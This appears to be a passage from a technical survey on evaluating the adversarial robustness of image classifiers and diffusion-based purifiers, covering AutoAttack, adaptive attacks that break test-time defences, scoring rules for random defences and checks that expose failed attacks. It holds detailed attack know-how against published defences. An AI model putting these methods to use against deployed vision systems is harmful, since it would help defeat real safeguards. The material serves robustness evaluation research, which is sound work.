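Adaptive Auto Attack also saves computation by giving up on some images early. Before each restart, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest loss, since the attack is least likely to succeed on them. It drops none at first, then 10%, then 20%, and eventually 97%, while the remaining images get more steps each. Dropped images count as robust, so dropping too many would make the defence look more robust than it is.

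On nearly 50 models, Adaptive Auto Attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack every time, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. The savings were smaller on the models where plain PGD overestimated robustness most. On one of these, robust accuracy was 66.72% under PGD, 36.45% under AutoAttack and 36.21% under Adaptive Auto Attack, which saved only about a third of AutoAttack's backward passes.

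A randomised purifier would make the ranking less reliable, because an image can have a low loss in one set of runs by chance. The evaluator would need to average the loss over enough runs before dropping any images.

### Choosing attacks for test-time defences

AutoAttack treats the model as a fixed function with usable gradients or scores, but purifiers often don't fit that description. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative process on each input before classifying it. They combined existing techniques (transfer from the bare classifier, BPDA, EOT and APGD) into a different attack for almost every defence. The table shows seven of the nine, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

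| Defence | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Transfer with APGD | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| HD | APGD, BPDA and EOT, plus transfer | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | RayS, using only predicted labels | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purifier | APGD and BPDA through intermediate images | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| AID-purifier | APGD and BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
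| Contrastive purifier | APGD, BPDA and EOT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP | APGD and EOT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of these defences made an already robust classifier weaker. The others either added little or nothing, or gave an unprotected classifier some protection, but much less than claimed.

The attacks had to suit the way each defence worked. The anti-adversary defence changes an image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. This flattens the loss and defeats attacks that rely on confidence scores, but it doesn't change the predicted label. RayS uses only that label, so it worked exactly as well against the defended model as against the undefended classifier. Transferring APGD examples from the undefended classifier worked slightly better, leaving 63.7% accuracy.

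The self-supervised purifier adjusts an image over several steps. BPDA with the identity normally uses the classifier's gradient at the final image only. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate and final images to push the whole sequence towards a mistake.

The evaluation of HD combined two transfer attacks, one made on the bare classifier and the other on a shorter version of the defence. On three classifiers, adding the bare-classifier attack lowered the result by only 0.1 to 0.6 points compared with the other attack alone. It took little work to add, but it mostly succeeded on the same images as the other attack.

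The study also found that transferring AutoAttack's images to another model can overstate that model's robustness, because AutoAttack by default returns the original, unperturbed image when it fails. SODEF's bare classifier withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so more than half of the images that evaluators transferred to SODEF were clean. SODEF's accuracy on the transferred set was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% on APGD examples that kept their perturbations even when they hadn't fooled the bare classifier. Evaluators therefore have to save the perturbed image even when an attack fails, since it may still fool another model.

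Croce and colleagues recommend strong white-box attacks on the full defence, using BPDA where gradients fail and EOT where there is randomness, with transfer and gradient-free attacks as checks. They regard attacks developed for static models as baselines only. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, followed this advice for a defence that switches off the neurons least relevant to the predicted class. They report an average gain of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 in the standard benchmark, but the average gain of 1.5 points they report under adaptive attacks built against their own defence is more believable.

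### Why AutoAttack can fail on a random defence

AutoAttack's version for random defences averages gradients over 20 runs and makes other changes to the standard attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD ran once with each loss, without targets, and Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops at the edge of the region where the model makes mistakes, so a little noise can push the image back out. When they tested FAB on one random classifier, accuracy was 63.07%, compared with 11.69% under APGD.

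With these changes, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all nine of their tests, which covered six random models. It has done worse on diffusion purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* compares it with plain PGD, with both attacks averaging 20 runs per step:

| Defence and limit | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 8/255 | 46.84% | 63.60% |
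| ADP, 8/255 | 33.48% | 59.53% |
| DiffPure, $\ell_2$ of 0.5 | 79.45% | 81.70% |
| ADP, $\ell_2$ of 0.5 | 73.32% | 79.57% |

PGD ran for 200 steps, while each AutoAttack run used 100. The shorter search alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 17 and 26 points. AutoAttack was stronger by 2.6 to 3.9 points on six adversarially trained classifiers in the same paper, although PGD ran for only 20 steps there.

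The most likely cause is APGD's 75% rule for choosing its step size. When noise is larger than the effect of a step, about half the steps appear to raise the loss, whether or not the attack is making progress. APGD then halves the step size at almost every check. Under the 8/255 limit, it would start with steps of 16 brightness levels, then drop to eight after step 22, four after step 41, and at most half a level after step 80. An early step with the wrong sign can move a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other, while the last steps hardly change the image. In Lee and Kim's tests, PGD moved every value by about 1.8 levels at each of its 200 steps.

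Noise also makes APGD's return to the best image unreliable. The image with the highest measured loss may have scored high only because of the random purifications used to measure it, so APGD can return to a worse image instead of a better one.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Lee and Kim found that the gap between the two attacks grew as the purifier added more noise. Croce and colleagues attacked ADP using APGD with only ten steps, averaging 200 runs at each step, and reached 33.7%, almost exactly what PGD achieved with 200 steps and 20 runs at each. Averaging ten times as many runs cuts the noise to about a third, and APGD's step-size rule then seems to have done no harm. However, Du and colleagues found almost no difference between APGD and PGD on DiffPure with 20 runs per step, so the problem doesn't appear in every set-up.

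Evaluators would be safer running both attacks and taking the worst case for each image than replacing AutoAttack with PGD, as Lee and Kim advised. Where Lee and Kim summarised attacks on several defences, they used the lower of the two totals, which is the best single attack. If AutoAttack broke any of the images that PGD missed, DiffPure's combined robust accuracy was below 46.84%. (With a random defence, some of that drop could come from giving the model more chances to make an unlucky mistake.)

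### When every attack has the wrong goal

Combining attacks doesn't help if they all aim at the wrong target. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in defences that add dummy classes.

The defence adds ten dummy outputs to a ten-class classifier, one for each real class. It trains the classifier to label clean cat images "cat" and adversarial cat images "dummy cat". At test time it maps "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an adversarial cat image labelled "dummy cat" is still classified correctly.

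Standard attacks try to make some other output exceed the correct one. If there are $K$ real classes and the dummy for class $y$ is number $y+K$, they look for

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

but the defended model makes a mistake only if

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 3 for dog, and an attack changes these scores to 2, 6 and 3. The attack passes the first test because dummy cat is now four points ahead of cat, but the defence still outputs "cat". To cause a real error, the attack has to raise dog above both cat outputs. It has moved further from that goal, since dog is now three points behind the higher cat output instead of two.

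All four attacks in AutoAttack target the first condition. Running low-compute attacks first can make matters worse, because an evaluator who uses the same condition to decide which images are already broken will drop those images before trying any later attack on them.

DAWA attacks both outputs at once. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms, one for the real class and one for its dummy, with the weight on the real class set by

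$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

With $c = 1$, the starting scores in the example give the real class a weight of 0.73. If the image moves towards the dummy class, as it did above, that weight falls to 0.02 and the attack acts almost entirely against the dummy.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, one dummy-class defence had 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. DAWA reduced this to 32.01% with 100 steps, and to 29.52% with 1,000 steps and a choice of target classes. A chart in the same paper shows 56.80% for AutoAttack and 26.42% for the longer attack, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both sets give a gap of about 30 points. On two similar defences, robust accuracy was 10 and 26 points lower under the longer attack than under AutoAttack.

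A simpler repair is to give an existing attack the larger of the two cat scores as the score for "cat". Yu and colleagues tested something close to this by making the weight switch abruptly between the two outputs. This attack was weaker than the gradual version, probably because lowering one output at a time keeps letting the other rise.

### Which attacks are worth adding

An extra attack helps most when it drops an assumption that the others share. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of APGD with nine runs that each targeted a different class, all using the DLR loss. The targeted runs did better on 35 of 36 models across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one model, they reduced robust accuracy to 37.54%, compared with 49.40% for the restarts. The four additional runs probably don't explain this 12-point gap, because the restarts kept moving towards the same few wrong classes,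 while the targeted runs had to try others.

Scionis and colleagues choose attacks by calculation, using minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If $d_a(x)$ is the size of the change that attack $a$ finds, the combined result is $d(x) = \min_a d_a(x)$. The robust accuracy at any limit $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$, so one evaluation covers every limit.

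They ran a large pool of attacks on 17 models, then built a smaller set greedily, repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack most narrowed the gap to the whole pool's result per added query. The set did almost as well on 13 models not used to choose it. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, which caps the total size of the changes, the FMN attack received only 100 of a possible 1,000 queries for its main run, because more queries rarely found anything the other attacks had missed.

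With 12,000 queries per image, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual $\ell_2$ limits. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ limits, it was at least as strong on five models and trailed by 0.2 points on average. Tripling the budget from 4,000 queries raised the $\ell_\infty$ score only from 99.29 to 99.57, on a scale where the whole pool scores 100. The common attacks evidently find nearly everything that attacks of their kind can find on adversarially trained classifiers with usable gradients.

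Extra queries can only lower measured robust accuracy, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its accuracy after 4,000 queries is already below that of an established defence after 12,000. This is sensible for a first screening, but the established defence's figure is also an upper bound, and a better attack on that defence could reverse the order.

A score near 100 also doesn't show whether all the attacks in the pool share a weakness. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fairly test defences with masked gradients. All of the pool's attacks would presumably push inputs towards the dummy class too, and the combination would still score close to 100 because it is compared only with the pool.

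For a diffusion purifier, running BPDA with three losses and ten starting points mostly repeats one failure, since every run uses the same wrong Jacobian. An evaluator gets more from PGD with EOT and accurate gradients, using a surrogate first and then exact gradients on the images that the surrogate attack didn't break. AutoAttack's random version is a reasonable second attack because it uses a different loss and a different rule for step sizes. A gradient-free attack is worth running on a small sample of images even if it usually does badly, because any image that it breaks and PGD doesn't is a sign that something is wrong with the gradients.

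## How should success be counted when the defence is random?

A random defence can classify the same attacked image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Evaluators therefore have to decide how many times to run each image and how to combine the results, and this choice can affect the reported accuracy as much as the attack does. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives three accuracy figures for one PGD attack on a diffusion purifier, tested on a small part of ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over attack steps 50 to 100, was 21.9% at its lowest point, and was 14.1% on a worst-case measure.

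### Four scoring rules

Suppose an evaluator has attacked $S$ images and runs the defence $N$ times on each. Let $k_{ij}$ be the class that run $i$ gives to image $j$, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if $k_{ij}$ is the correct class $y_j$ and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | How it scores an image |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run accuracy | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j c_{1j}$ | Right or wrong on one run |
| Average robustness | $\frac{1}{NS}\sum_j\sum_i c_{ij}$ | The share of runs that are right |
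| Worst-of-N robustness | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j \min_i c_{ij}$ | Right only if every run is right |
| Majority-vote robustness | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[\operatorname{mode}_i k_{ij} = y_j]$ | Right if the most common answer is right |

Take an image that the defence misclassifies in 10% of runs. The chance that ten independent runs all get it right is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so an attacker with ten tries has a 65% chance of at least one success. A majority of ten goes wrong only if at least six runs do:

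$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.00015$$

That is 0.015%. (Five-five ties are ten times as common, at 0.15%, so an evaluator who uses an even number of runs should state how to break them.)

As with votes on a gradient's sign, a majority vote does more harm than good if most runs give the same wrong answer.

Average robustness doesn't determine worst-of-N robustness. Suppose one defence is always right on half its images and always wrong on the rest, while another is right half the time on every image. Both have 50% average robustness, but worst-of-ten robustness is 50% for the first and 0.1% for the second.

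No image can change average robustness by more than $1/S$, so Kassis and colleagues seem mistaken in objecting that a few fragile images can dominate it. One run gives little information about a particular image, but the errors largely cancel over hundreds of images, so their claim that single-run testing is statistically invalid is too strong. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports 46.84% for DiffPure, with a spread of only 1.44 points. Single-run accuracy is a reasonable estimate of average robustness, but it can't show how often each image fails, which the other two measures depend on.

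### Matching the rule to the attacker

Average robustness is a suitable measure when the attacker gets one try, but many attackers get more. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the advantage of repeated tries the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. The attacker resends the same image and only needs to see whether it worked. If $p$ is the chance that one run misclassifies the image, the defence survives $N$ tries with probability $(1-p)^N$.

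How many tries an attacker gets depends on the system. Wang and colleagues, who proposed *DiffHammer*, give the example of a laboratory door with facial recognition that allows five attempts, so the right measure there is worst-of-five robustness. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often set no limit. Without a limit, any image on which the defence has a failure rate above zero eventually gets through. If that rate is one in 1,000, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 693 tries.

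Majority-vote robustness applies only to a defender who purifies each image several times and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10 the extra time can be small. Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds to purify one copy of an image on an A100 GPU, 6.54 seconds for ten copies and 26.53 seconds for 128.

An attacker can also resubmit an image to a voting defence. If the model misclassifies the image in 30% of runs, a majority vote over ten runs is wrong 4.7% of the time, and ten tries give the attacker a 38% chance of success. With 128 runs per vote, the chance is close to zero. Evaluators should therefore report the number of tries separately from the number of runs in each vote.

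The vote also has to average over all the randomness in the defence. DiffSmooth purifies an image once, adds fresh noise to several copies of the purified image and votes on those. Wang and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, and found average robustness of 63.18% and worst-of-ten robustness of 42.58%. The gap probably remains because the vote doesn't average over the noise in the purification.

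Lucas and colleagues propose removing the randomness by using the same random numbers every time, so that resubmitting an image always gives the same answer. They tested this on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Under repeated tries, the random version was less robust than the fixed one at every vote size they tested, including the 100 copies used by the method's designers. Fixing the numbers helps on average, but not for every image. An image that used to fail in 10% of runs has a 10% chance of failing every time once the numbers are fixed.

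Fixing the noise prevents one kind of attack but could help an attacker who knows the noise, because the perturbation then has to work against only that noise. Lucas and colleagues measured 67% robust accuracy for DiffPure with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% for the original random version. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness. But 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so their attack barely worked on the random version and the comparison is weak evidence about stronger attacks. The effect of fixing the noise may also depend on the defence. On randomised smoothing, it made almost no difference to their attack once each vote used at least five noisy copies of the input.

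Lucas and colleagues also recommend that designers who keep the randomness evaluate both the random defence and a deterministic version of it. This is sensible, as long as nobody treats the deterministic version's score as the random version's score.

### Why too few runs overestimate robustness

An evaluator who wants to know how a defence copes with $M$ tries may be tempted to estimate the failure rate from a few runs and calculate the rest. If $n$ of $N$ runs fail, the maximum-likelihood estimate of robustness to $M$ tries is

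$$\hat R = \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^M$$

Theorem 2 in the *DiffHammer* paper states that this estimate is too high on average when $N \le M$. For the image that fails in 10% of runs, the true chance of surviving ten tries is 34.9%. With one run, the estimate is 100% nine times out of ten and 0% otherwise, so it averages 90%.

| Runs per image | Average estimate of robustness to ten tries |
|---|---|
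| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 51% |
| True value | 35% |

The bias persists when $N$ exceeds $M$. For two or more tries, $(1-x)^M$ is convex, so random errors in the failure rate $x$ raise the average estimate however many runs the evaluator makes. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, and with 100 runs the average estimate is about 37%.

The theorem also states that an unbiased estimate with the smallest possible variance exists only if $N \ge M$. The expected value of any estimate from $N$ runs is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$, and it can't equal $(1-p)^M$ for every $p$ if $M$ is larger. When there are enough runs, the unbiased estimate is

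$$\hat R = \binom{N-n}{M} \Big/ \binom{N}{M}$$

This is the share of all possible sets of $M$ runs, drawn from the $N$ runs, that contain no failure. If two of 20 runs fail and $M = 10$, it gives 24%, while the maximum-likelihood estimate gives 35%. When $N = M$, it matches worst-of-N scoring.

Wang and colleagues found that single-run estimates overstated DiffPure's robustness against an attacker with ten tries by 17.9 points. When the attacker had five tries, estimates became stable and accurate with at least five runs. Wang and colleagues recommend using at least as many runs as the attacker has tries.

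### Scoring clean images the same way

A purifier also makes mistakes on unattacked images, and a worst-of-N score includes them. In Wang and colleagues' tests on clean CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure was right in 90.98% of runs, but it was right in all ten runs for only 76.56% of the images. *DiffHammer* reduced worst-of-ten robustness to 22.66%. The drop should be measured from 76.56%, which makes it 54 points. Measuring from 90.98% would give 68 points, but 14 of those would come from errors DiffPure makes without an attack.

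The baseline matters even more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 53.18% on average and 26.52% for worst-of-ten, so more than half of its apparent loss in worst-of-ten robustness was present before any attack. On an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the two clean accuracies were 97.03% and 95.31%, so the choice of baseline hardly mattered.

Kassis and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 89.06% next to their worst-of-ten results for DiffPure, but they measured clean accuracy with a single run per image. They argue that people normally use the defence this way. That is true for ordinary users, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the attack's effect, because the number of runs also differs.

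Comparisons with deterministic defences need the same care. One adversarially trained classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy by itself, and resubmitting an image to it doesn't change the output. When Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of this classifier and attacked with PGD, average robustness was 53.30% and worst-of-ten robustness was 36.32%. Adding DiffPure therefore lowered robustness by about seven points against an attacker with one try and about 24 points against an attacker with ten.

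### Stopping at the first lucky success

Many attack programs check the model's answer after each step and stop once it is wrong. For a deterministic defence this saves time and does no harm. But suppose a random defence gets an image wrong in 5% of runs and the attack has no effect. If the program checks one run at each of 100 steps, it has a 99.4% chance of recording a success. A new run on the saved image would still be wrong only 5% of the time.

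Stopping early can also weaken an attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* recommends looking for images with the highest expected loss instead of images that the model gets wrong once. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues designed DiffAttack to keep going after a misclassification. Du and colleagues plotted an example in which the loss was much lower at the model's first mistake than it was later, and it levelled off after about 20 steps.

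AutoAttack's version for random defences has a related problem. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces it to how the program selects adversarial images. The proposed repair evaluates images 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. On a DDIM purifier with 100 steps, robust accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ limit was 50.20% with the original program, 40.62% with the repaired one and 44.73% with PGD. According to Kassis and colleagues, the repaired test counts an attack as successful if the defence fails in any of 20 final runs. If so, part of the ten-point drop comes from stricter scoring rather than better adversarial images.

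Worst-of-ten tests can have the same fault. *DiffHammer* makes ten new runs at every attack step and returns the lowest score from any step. Kassis and colleagues stop at the first step where the attack succeeds. Over 100 steps, the attack can get 1,000 chances instead of ten. An image that fails in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, but is almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000.

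Wang and colleagues say that running the defence again at every step prevents information from leaking between the attack and its evaluation. This keeps each step's score fair, but picking the lowest of many scores still favours the attack. To measure ten tries, an evaluator should choose one final image per input and then run the defence on it ten more times.

### Scoring saved images separately

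Du and colleagues separate the attack from the scoring. Their attack uses exact gradients and saves its adversarial images, and a separate validation stage purifies each image 50 times. It then averages the classifier's output scores over the 50 runs and takes the class with the highest average. This resembles a majority vote, except that runs with more confident predictions count for more. Because the images are saved, evaluators can try different numbers of runs without repeating the attack. For their energy-based purifier, validation took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

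Averaging several runs per image made the results of the three repeated attacks on 60 DiffPure images look much more consistent. With a single run per image, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a standard deviation of 5.36 points. With 50 runs per image, the standard deviation was 1.67 points. Three trials give only a rough idea of the spread, and neither figure includes the variation from the choice of images, which would add about six points. Using a larger test set of 510 images should also reduce the standard deviation for single runs to a little under two points.

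Averaging changes both what the score measures and how noisy it is. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on 510 images under several attacks, all scored by Du and colleagues.

| Attack | Single run | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with exact gradients, $\ell_\infty$ | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DiffAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| BPDA, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| PGD with exact gradients, $\ell_2$ | 70.00% | 77.65% |

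Averaging lowers accuracy slightly in the first row, which suggests that many of those images fail in most runs. It raises accuracy in the other rows, so more of the failures there were occasional and averaging removes them. With little extra work, an evaluator can make this comparison to see whether an attack produces reliable adversarial images or depends on lucky runs.

DiffAttack's published result on DiffPure was 46.88%, about nine points below the single-run score in the table and 15 below the averaged one. The nine-point gap could come from lucky successes in the original count or from different images and settings. The other six points come from the scoring rule, since the two scores in the table use the same attack.

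### Comparing *DiffBreak*'s figures with others

Kassis and colleagues report both worst-of-ten and majority-vote results for the same defences on CIFAR-10, with corrected gradients for the exact attack.

| Defence and gradient | Worst-of-ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, exact | 7.03% | 16.8% |

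Exact gradients give a stronger attack than BPDA under either rule. But someone who compared BPDA's worst-of-ten score on DiffPure with the majority-vote score for exact gradients would wrongly conclude that BPDA was stronger by almost seven points.

Single-run figures have the same problem. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% for DiffPure with one final run per image, but the 31-point drop from there to 17.19% should not be credited to a better attack. Requiring ten correct runs instead of one can only lower the score, and the single-run test also used a smaller classifier and ten attack steps instead of 100. The majority-vote figure of 39.45% isn't comparable either, because voting can raise or lower a score, depending on how often each image fails.

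They also report 35.16% for DiffPure with one run on the larger classifier. This looks like the missing comparison, but they report the same figure for a different test, which used 20 attack steps and 20 final runs and counted a failure in any run against the defence. GDMP's 8.59% is also given for both tests, so it is unclear which test produced these numbers.

The number of runs in the vote also affects measured robustness. DiffPure's majority-vote robustness rose from 39.45% with ten runs to 47.72% with 128, even though the attack also averaged its gradients over 128 runs in the second case. An attack is more likely to win a small vote by luck, especially if it can stop at the first vote it wins. If an image is misclassified in 30% of runs, at least one of 100 ten-run votes would almost certainly misclassify it, but a 128-run vote would almost never do so. Worst-of-N robustness barely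 changed, from 17.19% with ten runs to 17.58% with 128, perhaps because ten new runs at every step already gave the attack many chances to succeed.

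## How can an evaluator tell a robust defence from a failed attack?

High accuracy under attack can mean that few adversarial examples exist or that the attack missed them, so evaluators have to test the attack as well as the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists dozens of checks, and each would have exposed the flaw in several published evaluations. The table shows six checks that suit purifiers.

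| Check | Expected result | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the attack steps, or the random runs per step | Accuracy barely changes | The attack stopped too early or its gradients were too noisy |
| Raise the perturbation limit | Accuracy keeps falling, to about zero with no limit | The attack can't follow the loss |
| Try random noise and attacks without gradients | They break almost nothing that the gradient attack missed | The gradient is masked or wrong |
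| Fix the defence's random numbers | The attack succeeds more often | The attack has a fault unrelated to randomness |
| Compare gradients on a shortened defence | The approximate and exact gradients agree | The code has a bug or the approximation is poor |
| Plant a weakness in the model | The attack finds it | The attack is too weak to support a claim |

Failing a check is stronger evidence than passing one. A completely ineffective defence could pass every check on the 2019 list, and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of its time, doesn't pass them all.

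### What the attack's results can reveal

Doubling the number of steps shows whether an attack was too short, but not whether its gradient has the same wrong signs at every step.

An evaluator can test the attack by raising the perturbation limit until any defence must fail. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. With no limit, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If a defence still scores well at either setting, the attack is broken.

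A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if gradient-free attacks often succeed where gradient attacks fail, the gradient attacks are probably flawed. This check is less useful for diffusion purifiers, because their randomness also defeats most gradient-free attacks.

A more direct check is to replace the gradient with random numbers. *Keep It Real* did this for Hyperprior, a neural network for image compression that can serve as a purifier. On ImageNet, with 400 PGD steps and a limit of 16/255, accuracy was 77.84% with the real gradient and 76.58% with a random one, so the real gradient was no better than random numbers for the attack. BPDA with a small network trained to imitate Hyperprior reduced accuracy to 0.02% at half that limit.

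### Checking the gradient itself

A purifier with five denoising steps often fits in memory, so an evaluator can compute its gradient by ordinary backpropagation and compare it with the gradient used in the attack. Both calculations must use the same noise. A gradient computed with checkpointing should match almost perfectly, as it did for Du and colleagues. A surrogate's gradient won't, so the useful measure is $w$, the share of the gradient's total size in entries with the wrong sign. Repeating the comparison at ten and 20 steps is worthwhile because some errors grow with the length of the purifier.

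This comparison can miss an error that both calculations share. If the software treats a guidance term as a constant, ordinary backpropagation leaves it out too. Running the defence forward avoids the problem. For any direction $v$, and with the noise held fixed,

$$\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta} \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v$$

In the earlier guided purifier example, the true slope was 2, but the faulty code gave about 700. Two forward runs would have exposed the error. The evaluator should try several values of $\delta$, because even a correct derivative can be useless, as it is when a defence rounds its input.

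Taking $v$ as the signs of an approximate gradient shows directly whether the attack's next step would raise the real loss.

An evaluator can also test an approximate gradient by making the approximation finer and checking whether accuracy under attack changes. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, attacked DiffPure with the adjoint method. Accuracy on 64 CIFAR-10 images was 76.56% when they called the solver once for the whole denoising process. It was 64.06% when they called it separately for each of the 100 steps, probably because the solver's errors no longer accumulated. If changing only the numerical method changes accuracy this much, the result doesn't yet measure the defence's robustness.

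### Warning signs that software can monitor

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic warnings, two of which apply before the attack starts. One appears when the gradient is zero or missing. The other appears when the loss at 100 points very close to the image differs from the loss at the image itself by 10% or more on average.

The other four apply to the attack's results:

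- The best loss so far improved by at least 1% of its total range during the last ten steps, so the attack hadn't finished.
- The attack fooled its substitute model but not the real defence.
- It found an adversarial image along the way but returned a later image that wasn't adversarial.
- It failed even without a perturbation limit.

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. The code returned the last image whether or not that image worked.

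Some of these warnings are harder to interpret when the purifier is random. The instability warning will appear for almost any purifier that draws fresh noise, and an adversarial image from the middle of an attack may have succeeded only because of the noise drawn at that step. The substitute-model warning works well for the surrogate process, because it counts images that fool the short purifier but not the full one.

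### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Make many small random changes to the image that stay well inside the perturbation limit, and at least one change that reaches it.
2. Run all these images through the defended model up to its last layer.
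3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The original and the slightly changed images go in one class, and the images at the limit go in the other. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model. The images at the limit are adversarial examples by construction, so a good attack should find one.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They compare this score with that of a random search that gets about as many tries, because finding a weakness that random noise can also find is little evidence that an attack works well.

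In an example with the earlier filter, which replaces two pixels with their average, the classifier's last hidden layer computes one feature, three times the first pixel minus the second. The planted weakness is where both pixels rise by eight levels, and the new class begins once their average has risen by four. BPDA that approximates the filter with the identity never changes the average, so it fails here too. At least one of twenty random changes would reach the new class 93% of the time.

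The test flagged 11 of 13 published evaluations, all of them known or later shown to be flawed. One attack, whose code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack, scored 0.04. With these statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test with a perfect score and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test for different reasons. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted model makes no mistakes on clean images, so the test didn't reveal this error. In the other, the planted weakness was too easy, since random search found it more than 75% of the time.

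The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms, because it included no sound evaluations of robust defences. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these 13 defences also failed the test. A low score therefore shows that an attack could be improved, but its result may still be close to correct.

A diffusion purifier may make step 3 impossible for many images. Its noise changes the output far more than a small input change does, so the new layer may not separate the two groups. Holding the noise constant would help, but the test would then cover only the deterministic version of the defence.

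### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how several of these checks work together. It feeds a classifier noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several of the classifier's layers and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and keeps only the third highest. Its designers tested the defence with AutoAttack. They also showed that an attack starting from a blank image, with no limit on how much it could change the image, drew recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

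Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found otherwise in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The original attack succeeded on only 60% of images with a planted weakness. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the randomness constant. They then improved the attack in stages, using 100 test images and limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255.

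| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and runs and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a simpler model and transferring the resulting images to the full defence. Differentiating the whole defence gave a worse attack, because CrossMax masked the gradient. Attacking a simplified copy is therefore worth trying even when the evaluator has enough compute to obtain the full gradient.

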